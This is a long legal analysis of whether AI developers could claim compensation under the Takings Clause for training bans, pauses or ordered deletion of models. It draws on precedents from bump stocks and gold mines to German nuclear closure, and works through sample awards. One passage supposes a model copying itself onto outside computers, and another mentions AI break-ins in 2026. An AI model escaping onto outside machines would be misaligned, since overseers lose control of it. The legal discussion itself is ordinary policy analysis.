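In its own bump-stock case, *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit denied compensation on a different ground. The federal government had banned the devices nationwide in 2019 at President Trump's direction, Courthouse News reports. After years of telling sellers that many bump stocks were legal, it reinterpreted an existing ban on machine guns to cover them and ordered owners to destroy them or hand them in. The court reasoned that Congress had banned new machine guns in 1986 and given the firearms bureau authority to interpret the ban, so buyers had never owned bump stocks free of the risk that the bureau would classify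 them as machine guns.

Developers of existing models could easily distinguish *McCutchen*, since no federal statute banned powerful models when they trained theirs. The case would matter far more for models trained after a ban. Suppose Congress bans any model that can automate AI research, and a company then trains one that the new department at first considers legal. If the department changes its mind, the government would argue that the company's rights in the model were limited from the start.

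*Garland v. Cargill* (2024), a challenge by an owner who had surrendered two bump stocks under protest, undercut the result in *McCutchen* three years later. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun under the 1986 statute, so the statute had never limited the owners' rights in the way the Federal Circuit assumed. *Cargill* interpreted a federal statute and did not address the Takings Clause, so it did not affect Maryland's ban or the reasoning in *Hogan*. *McCutchen*'s general principle can still apply when an earlier statute does cover the property.

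After *Cargill*, the government can argue that owners who obeyed the bump-stock ban have no takings claim, because an agency acting without legal authority does not take property on behalf of the United States. The Federal Circuit weakened that argument in *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), a case about the federal ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. It held that officials doing their normal job in good faith can cause a taking even if they misread their powers. But claims against the United States must be filed within six years, so bump-stock owners had only about nine months left to sue after *Cargill*. A developer that deleted a model on the department's orders could likewise run out of time if it waited for someone else's lawsuit to establish that the orders were invalid.

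In *Ocean State Tactical v. Rhode Island* (2024), the First Circuit also rejected a takings claim over a ban on gun magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Rhode Island had given owners 180 days to alter the magazines, sell them to a dealer or someone in another state, or hand them to the police. A nationwide ban on a model might offer no such choices. Researchers have no reliable way to remove a dangerous ability from a model while keeping the rest, and the pause would forbid modifying an advanced model in any case.

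### Forfeiture after a violation

*Per Se Non-Takings* lists forfeiture among the cases where courts refuse takings claims outright, even though the government ends up with the property. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the state confiscated a car that a man had used to meet a prostitute. His wife owned half of the car and did not know he had used it this way. The Supreme Court held that Michigan owed her no compensation because the state had lawfully acquired the car through a power other than eminent domain.

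In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), Puerto Rico seized a leased yacht after police found marijuana on board, and the leasing company lost it even though it did not know what its customers were doing. A cloud host could lose its machines the same way if a customer secretly ran an illegal training job. Congress has since created a defense for innocent owners in most federal civil forfeitures, but a new AI law might not include it.

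The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines limits punitive forfeitures. A court may strike one down if it is grossly disproportionate to the offense, which could protect a company that lost a $10 billion cluster over a run slightly above the cap. Congress also could not punish a company for training a model when that was legal. It could ban continued possession and then confiscate any models that companies kept, but a developer could still argue that the ban itself was a taking.

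### Taking half of a company's shares

Sanders's plan for a public wealth fund would give the federal government half of the stock of the major AI companies. The law professor Ilya Somin argued in June 2026 that this would be outright confiscation (*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, The Volokh Conspiracy). Taking only half of the stock would still be a taking, just as taking half of someone's house would be, and the Supreme Court found a taking in *Loretto*, where the cable equipment occupied far less than half a building.

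Sanders claims that the measure is a tax. Somin replies that an ordinary tax raises revenue, whereas Sanders says openly that he also wants control of the companies, and control over how property is used is central to owning it. Sanders justifies the measure by arguing that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, much of it without permission. Somin answers that houses, cars and refrigerators also depend on earlier people's knowledge, and that writers whose work a company copied illegally can sue for damages. Giving shares to the government would not compensate those writers.

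The tax argument deserves more weight than Somin gives it, because courts generally do not treat taxes as takings, even when they are very high. But *Horne* supports Somin's conclusion. The raisin program also made owners hand over a percentage of specific property, and the Court held that this was a taking even though the owners might later receive some profits. If a company could pay the same amount in cash, the measure would look much more like a tax. It might then face a different constitutional problem, because Congress must divide direct taxes among the states by population unless they are taxes on income, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether that rule covers a tax on wealth.

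The claim would belong mainly to shareholders. Suppose a company with 100 million shares had to issue another 100 million to the fund. The company would still own all its chips and models, but each existing investor's stake would fall by half. This claim would not help a developer that only had to stop training, since its investors would keep their full stakes.

### Destroying property in an emergency

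In an emergency, the government can sometimes destroy property without paying. At the end of December 1941, as Japanese forces closed in on Manila, the U.S. Army blew up oil companies' storage terminals there to keep the enemy from using them. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles it had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the government owed nothing more. Justice William O. Douglas argued in dissent that the public should pay for the terminals because the Army had destroyed them for everyone's benefit.

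The exception is older than *Caltex* and applies outside war. Cities have long been able to tear down a house to stop a fire from spreading, and in a footnote to *Lucas*, Scalia extended the exception to "other grave threats" to life and property. Musser suggests that it might protect some AI rules. It would fit best if a model were copying itself onto outside computers and officials ordered its developer to erase every copy within hours.

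A general ban would be difficult to defend in the same way. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), the Supreme Court required the danger to be immediate or impending and the need to be too urgent to wait for other measures. Congress would probably spend months debating a ban and might give companies more time to comply. A company could also show that disconnecting a model from the internet would have contained it while a court considered the case.

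The Federal Circuit has required the government to prove an imminent danger and an actual need to destroy the property before it can use necessity as a defense. In *TrinCo Investment v. United States* (2013), the Forest Service had deliberately burned a company's timber to slow a wildfire. The government argued that fighting a wildfire was automatically a necessity, but the court disagreed and let the company sue.

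The Supreme Court may also narrow the exception. In 2024, it declined to hear the case of Vicki Baker, a Texas homeowner whose house police wrecked while pursuing a fugitive. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that the Court had never decided whether the government may destroy an innocent person's property without paying for it, as long as the destruction was necessary to protect the public.

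## How courts have treated industries closed by law

Governments have closed whole industries that were legal when their owners invested, and many of those owners sued for their losses. Their cases are the closest guide to how courts might treat a stranded developer, meaning a company that invested in chips, sites or unfinished models for a kind of training that the law then forbids. American owners have usually lost, but for widely varying reasons, some of which would not apply to AI.

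### Gold mines that harmed nobody

In 1942, American copper mines needed machinery and skilled workers for the war, and gold mines had both. The War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, first cut gold mines off from new equipment. On October 8, it ordered nonessential gold mines to close, exempting small ones. Owners had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. The Board lifted the order on June 30, 1945, after the large mines had stood idle for almost 31 months.

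The owners claimed that the government had taken their right to mine during that time. The government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million if they won. The Court of Claims ruled for six companies but dismissed the claims of three others because they had not shown that, without the order, they would have had enough machinery and supplies to keep mining. A developer's claim could fail for the same reason if it could not have obtained the chips or electricity for its planned training run.

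The U.S. Supreme Court then also ruled against the six mine owners, in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). Justice Harold Burton emphasized that the government had never occupied or used the mines or their equipment. It had hoped the idle miners would move to copper mines but did not order them to, and few did. Burton treated the owners' losses as a side effect of reasonable wartime regulation and considered temporary economic restrictions minor compared with the loss of life in war. Seven years earlier, in *United States v. Pewee Coal*, the Court had required the government to pay a coal company because the government had formally taken possession of the company's mine to prevent a strike.

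Justice John Marshall Harlan, whose grandfather wrote *Mugler*, dissented. He pointed out that no other order of the Second World War expressly shut down a lawful and productive industry at such cost. The mines had no other use, and the government got all it wanted from them once the owners stopped work and let the miners go. Harlan thought the right to payment should not depend on whether officials had physically taken possession of the mines.

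*Central Eureka* is probably the government's best precedent for an uncompensated pause on training. Nobody claimed that gold mining was dangerous, so a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe would have a stronger justification. A developer could also run its chips for inference during a pause, whereas the gold mines had no other use.

A developer would answer that the order closing the gold mines was a wartime measure. It could add that in 1945 the gold was still in the ground and the official price was still $35 an ounce. The mine owners lost income for a few years and had to pay to reopen, but their main asset, unlike idle chips, had not aged.

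### Losing customers instead of property

Huntleigh USA screened passengers and baggage for about 75 airlines at about 35 airports. On November 19, 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Congress gave that work to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, which had three months to take over. Huntleigh lost 3,000 screeners and kept only its porter, wheelchair and cleaning services, according to Missourinet's *Airport screening company sues over loss of business* (2003).

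In *Huntleigh USA Corporation v. United States* (2008), the Federal Circuit rejected a takings claim by a company that had screened passengers for airlines. The government agreed that Huntleigh's contracts and goodwill were property, but the court held that Congress had only "frustrated" the company's business by relieving airlines of their duty to screen passengers. The law left Huntleigh with no customers but never expressly forbade it to screen anyone. Its contracts also gave it little protection, since they generally let either side leave on 30 to 90 days' notice.

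The court relied on *Omnia*, the steel contract case, and on two of its own decisions. In one, NL Industries had built vehicles to carry spent nuclear fuel, and the vehicles became useless when the president decided not to allow a reprocessing project. In the other, Air Pegasus leased a heliport in Washington and had to abandon it after regulators banned the flights it served. Neither company owned what the government had restricted.

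These rulings would defeat most claims by companies that work for AI developers, such as firms that write training data or test unfinished models.

If Congress banned large private runs and gave the work to a national laboratory, a developer might argue, as the company in *Huntleigh* did, that the government had taken over its business. The court answered that the government had started doing the work itself without acquiring the company or its contracts. A government monopoly on large runs would therefore not automatically be a taking of every developer's business. A developer would still have its separate complaint about the chips, and it would have a much stronger claim if the laboratory occupied its data center.

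### Machines that became illegal to own

Warren Holliday's company began distributing video poker machines in South Carolina in 1976. On July 1, 1999, the state passed a law banning possession of such machines starting a year later. When the ban took effect, the company owned 532 working machines that had cost about $7,000 each, or roughly $3.7 million in total. Holliday said they were worthless because he had modified them to meet South Carolina's specifications and nobody could use them elsewhere.

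In 2007, the Fourth Circuit rejected the claim on two grounds in *Holliday Amusement Company of Charleston, Incorporated v. South Carolina*. Judge Wilkinson first doubted that Holliday could sue in federal court before asking the state's courts for compensation, a requirement the Supreme Court abandoned in 2019. He then wrote that Holliday would lose anyway, because states have always had wide power to restrict or ban gambling and owners of personal property had been on notice since *Lucas* that they should expect severe rules. He compared the machines to beer that could no longer be sold under Prohibition.

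Holliday argued that decades of legality had given him a reasonable expectation that his business could continue. Wilkinson replied that prudent investors know politics swings between permitting and restricting such businesses. South Carolina later started its own lottery, but that did not help Holliday because the court thought a state could ban some forms of gambling and allow others. In a footnote, Wilkinson added that the claim would also fail under the Penn Central test, mainly because investors in a traditionally regulated industry have weak grounds for expecting their businesses to continue.

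A ban on possessing certain models would put a developer in much the same position as Holliday. A year's notice would help little if nobody could legally buy the developer's weights. The developer's best argument is that gambling, unlike training large models, has a long history of prohibition.

That answer might not be enough in the Fourth Circuit. In 2020, the court cited *Holliday* when it upheld Maryland's ban on bump stocks in *Hogan*, according to *CA4 no taking when Maryland outlawed rapid fire trigger activators* (2020). The court thus extended *Holliday* beyond gambling, relying on the government's broad control over personal property in general. But guns are also heavily regulated, so neither case shows how the rule applies to an industry that was largely unregulated when the owner invested. The circuit covers Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers,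 but it would not hear a large claim over a federal ban.

### A gold deposit without a permit

The Seven Up Pete Venture leased about 3,000 acres from the state of Montana and found roughly 9 million ounces of gold and 20 million ounces of silver there. It could profitably recover about half of this by digging an open pit and using cyanide to dissolve the metal out of the ore. Gold sold for a little under $300 an ounce in late 1998, so the recoverable gold alone was worth about $1.3 billion before mining costs.

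The company applied for an operating permit in November 1994. The environmental review was still unfinished in July 1998, when the state stopped work on it because the company had not paid its share of the cost. That November, Montana voters banned open-pit gold and silver mining with cyanide. The ban took effect at once and exempted mines that already had permits, but the company did not have one.

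In the Montana Supreme Court's *Seven Up Pete Venture v. State* (2005), the company claimed a right to the chance of getting a permit, not a right to use cyanide. It wanted the value of its leases just before the ban, discounted for the risk that the state would have refused the permit. This was a sensible claim, since a buyer would have paid something for that chance. But the court held that an applicant has a property right in a permit only when officials have almost no discretion to refuse it, no matter how likely they are to approve it. The leases themselves made mining conditional on a permit, and state law had required one before the company acquired them. The court also ruled that the leases had lapsed, The Northern Miner reported.

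The decision would matter most to developers that bought chips after Congress created a charter system. If the new department had real discretion to refuse a charter, a company that bought chips hoping to get one would have no property right to a charter, even if the department had approved every earlier applicant. The company would have a better argument if the statute required the department to approve any run that met fixed safety standards.

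In 2000, Montana voters banned game farms from charging people to shoot captive animals such as elk, which had been the farms' main source of income, and stopped owners from transferring their licenses. The Montana Supreme Court found no taking in *Buhmann v. State* (2008). Owners could still keep their herds, sell meat and antlers, or sell the animals in states where paid shooting was legal. Those uses were less profitable, much as inference might be for a cluster built for training. A dissent in the companion case, *Kafka v. Montana Department of Fish, Wildlife & Parks*, objected that the state could now end any controversial business by cutting off its income, without paying the owner.

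### The coal owners who won

Whitney Benefits owned the coal under 1,327 acres of the Powder River Basin in Wyoming. Its partner, the construction company Peter Kiewit Sons', spent $1 million on preliminary tests and applied to the state for a mining permit in March 1976, according to the U.S. Claims Court (1989). On August 3, 1977, before the company had a permit, Congress banned surface mining that would disrupt farming on certain river valley floors in the West. Most of the coal lay under such a valley, and surface mining was the only way to get it out.

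In *Whitney Benefits, Inc. v. United States* (1991), the Federal Circuit affirmed an award of $60,296,000 to the coal's owners, plus interest from the day the ban passed. The owners had valued the coal at $300 million.

Like the Montana venture, Whitney and its partner had applied for a permit and lost the only practical method of mining before they got an answer. But the Montana company held state leases that promised nothing without a permit, whereas Whitney owned its coal outright. Montana's court therefore asked whether the company had a right to the permit, while the Federal Circuit asked whether Whitney had a right to its coal, which it plainly did. A developer would want a court to ask whether it has a right to its chips.

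The court's choice of denominator, the property against which it measured the loss, also helped Whitney. The government argued that the owners had not lost everything, because they could still farm some of the surface. The court considered only the coal and found the loss total, because Wyoming law treats coal as separate from the land above it and the partner had bought part of the surface only to make mining easier. The government also argued that the owners still had something valuable, because Congress had offered to exchange such coal for federal coal elsewhere. The court replied that an offer to pay makes no sense if nothing has been taken.

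The government also raised a harmful-use defense, relying partly on *Mugler* and *Miller*. The court rejected it because Congress had let existing mines under valley floors continue, along with mines that barely touched a valley floor. The court thought Congress would hardly have done that if it regarded all such mining as a nuisance. After a Wyoming congressman warned that Whitney might qualify for the exemption, Congress changed the bill to prevent it.

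A training ban that spared existing projects would be open to the same criticism. Suppose Congress let three companies finish runs already underway but stopped a fourth that had built its site and was about to start. The fourth company could cite *Whitney* to argue that Congress did not consider such runs too dangerous to allow. The government might answer that three more runs are less dangerous than an unlimited number. That argument is stronger for AI runs than it was for coal mining if each run adds to the risk.

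The rest of *Whitney* is harder for an AI developer to rely on, because the case concerned an interest in land and the coal had no other use, whereas even the specialized site in the earlier example kept some of its value.

Evidence of danger at a particular site can also change the result. In 2001, the Federal Circuit rejected a claim by Rith Energy, which had permits to mine coal in Tennessee and had already started. The government found potentially toxic material in the ground, concluded that acid drainage could pollute nearby groundwater and stopped most of the mining, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Rith Energy, Inc. v. United States* (2001). Officials stopped Rith because of what they found on its land, whereas Congress had protected valley floors as a category. By analogy, the government would have a stronger case if it had tested a developer's models and found dangerous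 behavior than if it relied only on the size of the training run.

### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's closure of its nuclear industry is the best-known modern example of a country abandoning a technology because of a small chance of disaster. German law does not bind American courts, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide who should pay for investments the government had recently encouraged.

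A 2002 German law gave each nuclear plant a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce. Companies could move these allowances between plants, and the law set no closing dates. On December 8, 2010, a new government increased the allowances by enough to keep the plants running for an average of 12 more years. The Fukushima disaster in Japan began on March 11, 2011. By the end of July, Germany had passed a law that canceled the increase and, for the first time, set a closing date for each plant. E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law.

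The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the amendment on December 6, 2016 (*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016). It found no expropriation, because an expropriation requires the state or someone else to acquire the property, and the state had closed the nuclear plants without acquiring them. This reasoning resembles Justice Harlan's about Mugler's brewery and the Fourth Circuit's in *Hogan*.

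In Germany, however, a law that merely restricts property must still be proportionate, and sometimes that requires the state to compensate the owner. The court applied this rule separately to each of the companies' losses.

The largest loss was the extra 12 years, and the state owed nothing for it. The companies had not earned those years or given anything up for them. Parliament had granted the years for energy policy reasons and withdrew them within months. The court also let Parliament react to Fukushima, even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German plants. It reasoned that decisions about a high-risk technology depend heavily on whether the public accepts the risk, so an event that changes only public awareness can still be a valid reason to act. A government could make a similar argument about the AI break-ins of 2026, though developers would be right to say that a change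 in public mood is a weak reason to impose large losses on a few companies.

The court treated the 2002 allowances differently. They were part of a settlement that had ended the plants' unlimited right to operate, and RWE had received one of them for dropping a claim against a German state. Because of the new closing dates, RWE and Vattenfall could not use all their allowances in their own plants. The court noted that Parliament could have avoided this by staggering the dates differently, without delaying the final exit. It required Parliament to give the two companies more time, compensation or some other remedy.

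The state also had to provide a remedy for some wasted investments, because the extension had encouraged companies to spend money on their plants and they did not have to expect Parliament to reverse itself so soon. The remedy covered only investments made between December 8, 2010, when Parliament approved the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the environment ministry announced a moratorium. E.ON said it had spent several hundred million euros relying on the longer lifetimes, according to FluxEnergie's *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*.

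The companies waited several more years for the money. Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but it could take effect only with the European Commission's approval or a binding statement from the Commission. The Commission's competition department sent only a nonbinding letter. In *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court found that the law had therefore never taken effect. The law would have been inadequate anyway. Companies first had to try to sell their unused allowances to competitors on reasonable terms, without knowing which terms the government would later consider reasonable, so they had to either accept a bad price or risk getting nothing.

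In March 2021, the German government agreed to pay about €2.428 billion to settle all the disputes over the nuclear phaseout, and the companies agreed to bring no more lawsuits, according to the government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. The plants still had to close on schedule. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. About €2.3 billion was for electricity that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce, and the remaining 5 percent or so was for wasted investments, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*.

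A developer that bought chips between January 2025 and September 2026 might compare itself with the companies that invested during those 98 days. The comparison supports a fairness argument, but the German companies had relied on an act of Parliament that specifically extended their right to operate, while American developers relied on a president's policy and the absence of a ban. Even under the German approach, a developer would probably recover only some of its spending, not the profits it had expected from future models.

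The German court also protected investments made until the ministry's announcement, five days after the disaster. If an American court took a similar approach, developers would lose protection for new investments when the government formally acted, not when a dangerous incident first made a ban seem possible.

### Foreign investors

Vattenfall also pursued Germany through international arbitration in Washington, and the 2021 settlement ended that case too, according to NucNet's *Government agrees nuclear phaseout compensation with energy companies* (2021). Investment treaties often let a foreign company claim compensation from a government without going through its courts. An American developer could not use one against the United States, but some of its foreign investors might, if their home country has a suitable agreement. They would have to overcome the police-powers doctrine, under which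 a genuine public welfare measure is not an expropriation if the government adopts it in good faith and without discrimination. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, the tobacco company challenged rules that required graphic warnings on cigarette packs and allowed only one version of each brand. The tribunal found the rules a valid use of police powers. Uruguay did not have to prove that they had directly improved public health, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris Sàrl v. Uruguay* (2016). In July 2016, the tribunal dismissed every claim and ordered the company to pay the arbitration costs and $7 million toward Uruguay's legal expenses, as IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* reports. Some American agreements, including the one with South Korea, contain a similar provision on public welfare rules, with an exception for rare cases. A foreign investor would have a stronger claim if the ban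 treated foreign-owned companies worse than American ones.

### Which closures led to payment

| Activity closed | Notice | Other uses left | Payment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining, 1942 | 7 to 60 days | None until 1945 | None | Temporary wartime rule, no seizure |
| Private airport screening, 2001 | 3 months | Other airport services | None | The law regulated the airlines |
| Video poker, 1999 | 1 year | None, according to the owner | None | Personal property used for gambling |
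| Gold mining with cyanide, 1998 | None | No profitable ones, according to the company | None | No permit, so no right to mine |
| Coal under valley floors, 1977 | None | None for the coal | $60.3 million plus interest | Total loss of coal the company owned |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | None to 11 years | None after closing | About €2.4 billion | Lost allowances and recent reliance on the law |

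These cases are too few and too varied to give odds, but they suggest which facts matter. Neither the amount of notice nor the danger of the activity separated winners from losers. Whitney won after receiving no notice, while Holliday lost despite having a year's notice and suffering a total loss. Gold miners lost although they threatened nobody, and German nuclear companies received billions although the court accepted that their plants were risky.

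The best predictor of compensation is whether the owner already had a firm legal right to do what the new law stopped. Whitney owned the coal, and the German companies had a statutory right to produce specific amounts of electricity. Huntleigh had only customers who could leave, and the Montana company only hoped for official approval. A developer that owns its chips is in a stronger position than Huntleigh or the Montana company, but it has no statutory grant like the German companies'.

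The next most useful question is whether the property still has any other use. Most developers would have a weaker claim than the owner in *Whitney* because their property could be used for something else. A total loss seems to help an owner much more when the property is land and the ban is permanent. The gold mine and poker machine cases therefore do not contradict *Whitney*, since the mines were closed only temporarily and the machines were not land.

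Exemptions also matter, but mainly to an owner who already has a serious claim. They defeated the government's nuisance defense in *Whitney* but did not change the outcome for Holliday or the Montana venture. A ban that let competitors finish their runs would do the most harm to a developer left with a nearly worthless training site, but it would also give that developer its best chance of compensation.

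## What a successful claim wins, and how a statute can change the outcome

A developer that won a takings case against a training ban would normally receive money, and the ban would stay in force. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts have no basis for blocking a taking if the owner has an adequate way to get compensation afterward. A company that wants to keep training needs another argument, such as that the official who imposed the ban had no power to do so.

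### Suing the United States

Until the 1870s, owners usually could not make the government pay the full value of what it had taken. They sued the responsible official or company for trespass, and if they won, a court ordered the property returned. For federal takings, the Tucker Act of 1887 lets owners sue the United States for money in what is now the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge hears the case without a jury. A permanent appropriation called the Judgment Fund pays successful claims, so Congress does not have to vote on each one.

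The right to payment begins when the taking occurs, and a later repeal does not cancel it. If Congress imposed a pause that amounted to a taking and lifted it after two years, the government would still owe developers for those two years.

A developer that wants both an injunction and money has to plan its lawsuits carefully. Only an ordinary federal court can block a ban, and a federal statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim for payment while the owner has a suit over substantially the same facts pending elsewhere. A company that spent several years trying to overturn the ban could use up most of the six years it has to sue for payment.

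### Suing a state

Rose Mary Knick owned 90 acres in Scott Township, Pennsylvania, with a small family graveyard. The township ordered all cemeteries to stay open to the public during daylight hours, and Knick argued that this took her property. Under a 1985 precedent, she had to seek compensation in state court first. But if she lost there, that ruling would generally bar her federal claim. The Supreme Court overruled the precedent by five votes to four and let owners go straight to federal court under Section 1983, a civil rights law from 1871.

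*Knick* would help a developer whose county banned large clusters, but it would help much less against a state. The Sixth Circuit pointed out that Knick had sued a township, which has no sovereign immunity (Inverse Condemnation, 2020). The Eighth Circuit likewise kept a claim against North Dakota out of federal court (Inverse Condemnation, 2023). Section 1983 is a separate obstacle because it allows suits against a "person," and the Supreme Court has held that a state is not one (Nahmod Law, 2020). Given these rulings, the Congressional Research Service's *Takings Claims in DeVillier v. Texas Awash in Procedural Matters* is too optimistic in suggesting that owners can choose between state and federal court when they sue a state.

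In *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), the Supreme Court did not decide whether the Takings Clause by itself lets an owner sue a state, because Texas law already allowed such suits. A developer could bring a similar suit in most states, but would have to persuade state judges. Roberts noted in *Knick* that Ohio is the exception, since an owner there must ask a court to order the government to begin condemnation proceedings.

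If a state offered no way to get compensation, a court might block the ban itself. According to Musser, the First Circuit struck down the whole Massachusetts cigarette disclosure law because the law had no mechanism for compensation.

### Bans that an official had no power to issue

A president might pause training by executive order. Mark and Scher argue that agencies would need new legislation to restrict AI development, so a court could well find such a pause unlawful. A developer would then want compensation for the months before the court ruled, and the government might reply that an unlawful order is not an act of the United States.

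The government made that argument about the eviction ban the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued in September 2020. The CDC relied on its power to stop diseases from spreading between states. Congress extended the ban for one month, and the CDC then extended it several more times. In August 2021, the Supreme Court let a ruling against the ban take effect because the CDC had almost certainly exceeded its authority. Landlords sued for compensation. The government had spent months defending the ban as lawful, but it argued in response that it owed them nothing because the ban was unauthorized.

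Judge Prost rejected this argument in the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). Even if an order was illegal, the court asks whether the official was acting within the normal scope of the job, for example by trying in good faith to carry out an act of Congress. If so, the government is responsible unless Congress had explicitly forbidden the action or otherwise made clear that it did not want the action taken. The CDC passed this test because controlling disease is its job and several judges had found its reading of the statute persuasive.

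The older cases that Prost distinguished show when the government would escape liability. In one, an army general seized property under a law that gave that power only to the secretary of war, and the government owed nothing for the period before the secretary approved. In another, the military wanted to expand a base after Congress had twice rejected the expansion.

Suppose the Commerce Department imposed a pause under an existing emergency statute and a court struck it down eight months later. Under *Darby*, developers could seek payment for those eight months if the department had read the statute in good faith, but probably not if Congress had passed a law forbidding such pauses. A bill's failure in committee should not count as a prohibition, because Congress as a whole would not have rejected the bill. If the White House ordered the pause without relying on any statute, the government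 would have a better defense, because the order would not be an attempt to carry out an act of Congress.

Developers would still have to prove a taking. The landlords in *Darby* alleged a physical taking because tenants who paid no rent stayed in their buildings. A pause on training, by contrast, would leave developers in control of their chips. An order to delete weights might count as a physical taking. In May 2025, the Court of Federal Claims let bump-stock owners proceed on a physical takings theory after the Supreme Court had rejected the rule that made them destroy their devices. The government argued that it had seized nothing, but the court held that a formal demand backed by criminal penalties was enough, according to Inverse Condemnation's *Court of Federal Claims*. The decision is only a trial court's ruling on the complaint, but a developer's claim against the federal government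 would start in the same court.

*Darby* could still be overruled. The full Federal Circuit declined to rehear it in June 2025, with three judges dissenting (*Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, 2025). Judge Dyk cited more than a century of Supreme Court statements that an official who lacks legal authority cannot make the government liable for a taking. Judge Chen, who thought *Darby* was right, called Dyk's reading reasonable and asked the Supreme Court to settle the question. The government let its deadline for seeking Supreme Court review pass on November 3, 2025, according to a landlords' trade group that had helped bring the suit (Poist, 2025, *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*). But the government has good reason to raise the issue again, because Dyk estimated that liability could exceed $50 billion.

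If Dyk's view prevailed, a developer's only real protection against an unlawful pause would be a quick injunction. The Supreme Court upheld one in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), after President Truman seized most of the nation's steel mills without authority from Congress. It didn't leave the companies to seek compensation later, partly because its earlier cases cast doubt on whether they could get any.

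### What the court would pay for

Compensation is usually fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Pung v. Isabella County* (June 2026), the Supreme Court made an exception for tax sales. A Michigan county had sold a family's home over a debt of $2,241.93. The house was assessed at $194,400 but sold for only $76,008 at auction, and the Court held that the family could recover only the auction price minus the debt. Justice Alito reasoned that owners can usually avoid a tax sale by borrowing or selling. A developer could not avoid a training ban that way, and Alito confirmed that fair market value remains the default when the government takes property for public use.

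But he also repeated that courts may use another measure when market value is too hard to find or would cause "manifest injustice to owner or public". Both exceptions could apply to a deleted model. With few comparable sales, a court might have to rely on the cost of retraining the model or on its income. The government might argue that paying full price for a model nobody should have is unjust to the public.

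Courts base compensation on what the owner lost, not what the government gained. If a ban prevented a catastrophe that would have cost trillions of dollars, developers could not claim a share of the savings. The same rule can leave an owner with nothing, as it did in *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003). A state took the interest on small sums that lawyers held for clients, and the Supreme Court awarded nothing because the clients could not have earned any net interest on their own.

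Developers would also argue over the valuation date. If investors expected a ban, a site's price might fall months before the law passed, and the government could try to use the lower price as the starting value. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Court held that the government did not have to pay for a rise in land prices that its own project had caused. A developer could reasonably ask a court to likewise disregard a fall in price caused by the expected ban.

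Courts generally base compensation for a temporary pause on rental value. Suppose a site could earn $250 million a month if used for training and $100 million if used for inference. If an 18-month pause on training were a taking, the award would be about the $150 million monthly difference times 18, or $2.7 billion. The owner could not also recover for the chips' aging, because they would have aged during those months anyway.

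The owner also receives interest from the date of the taking, as Roberts confirmed in *Knick*. Takings cases often last many years, so interest can become a large part of the award.

The owner mostly could not recover expected profits from a model that nobody has trained. Under *Mitchell*, compensation for land does not include the owner's lost business. In *Olson v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court excluded value that depends on events that are possible but not reasonably probable. A future model's profits depend on whether the run succeeds, what rivals release and how long customers stay. Expected profits can still affect the award indirectly, because a buyer would pay more for a cluster that can train profitable models. If the court has already used that price, adding the profits separately would count them twice. A model that already had paying customers would be easier to value,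 since its owner would have sales records.

### An illustrative award

The example below returns to the specialized site whose value a ban cut from $10 billion to $1.5 billion. Its owner had also spent $500 million on an interrupted training run, owes $1 billion for cloud capacity it no longer needs, and expected $20 billion in profits from its next model. The court finds a taking and enters judgment six years later, with interest compounding at 4 percent a year.

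| Item | Owner's claim | Probable award after a win |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the site's value | $8.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Interrupted run | $0.5 billion | $0 to $0.5 billion |
| Unneeded cloud capacity | $1 billion | None |
| Profits from the next model | $20 billion | None |
| Interest | $8 billion | $2.3 to $2.4 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $10.8 to $11.4 billion |

If the owner had a 40 percent chance of winning, the claim would be worth about $4.4 billion on average, before legal costs. A government facing five such claims could not safely budget for five times that average, because one appeals court would decide the main legal questions for all five. The government might therefore pay nothing or about $55 billion.

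### Drafting a ban with compensation in mind

Permitting inference probably does more than any other provision to limit what the government owes, because it preserves much of the equipment's value. Letting owners train smaller models helps for the same reason.

Lead time reduces the loss because owners can keep using their equipment while it ages. If the specialized site would have lost 30 percent of its value in a year anyway, leaving it worth $7 billion, a ban delayed by a year would destroy 85 percent of that, or about $6 billion, instead of $8.5 billion. But developers might spend that year rushing to finish the runs Congress feared most. Congress could instead stop large runs immediately and give owners time to sell sites, renegotiate contracts or convert their networks.

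An exemption for runs already under way would remove claims for interrupted work but, as in *Whitney*, would help other owners argue that Congress did not really consider the activity a nuisance. In the example, the interrupted run accounts for at most $0.5 billion of the award before interest. Reimbursing its documented costs would be cheaper than weakening the defense against an $8.5 billion claim, and would not let the developer finish another potentially dangerous model.

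The government could also buy the chips. If it paid $10 billion for the specialized site and later resold the equipment for $1.5 billion, its net cost would be $8.5 billion, about what it would pay if it lost in court, but without the interest. It might get more value by using the chips for permitted research instead of reselling them. An offer to buy would not necessarily defeat a takings claim, as *Whitney* showed, so Congress should require owners who accept to give up their right to sue.

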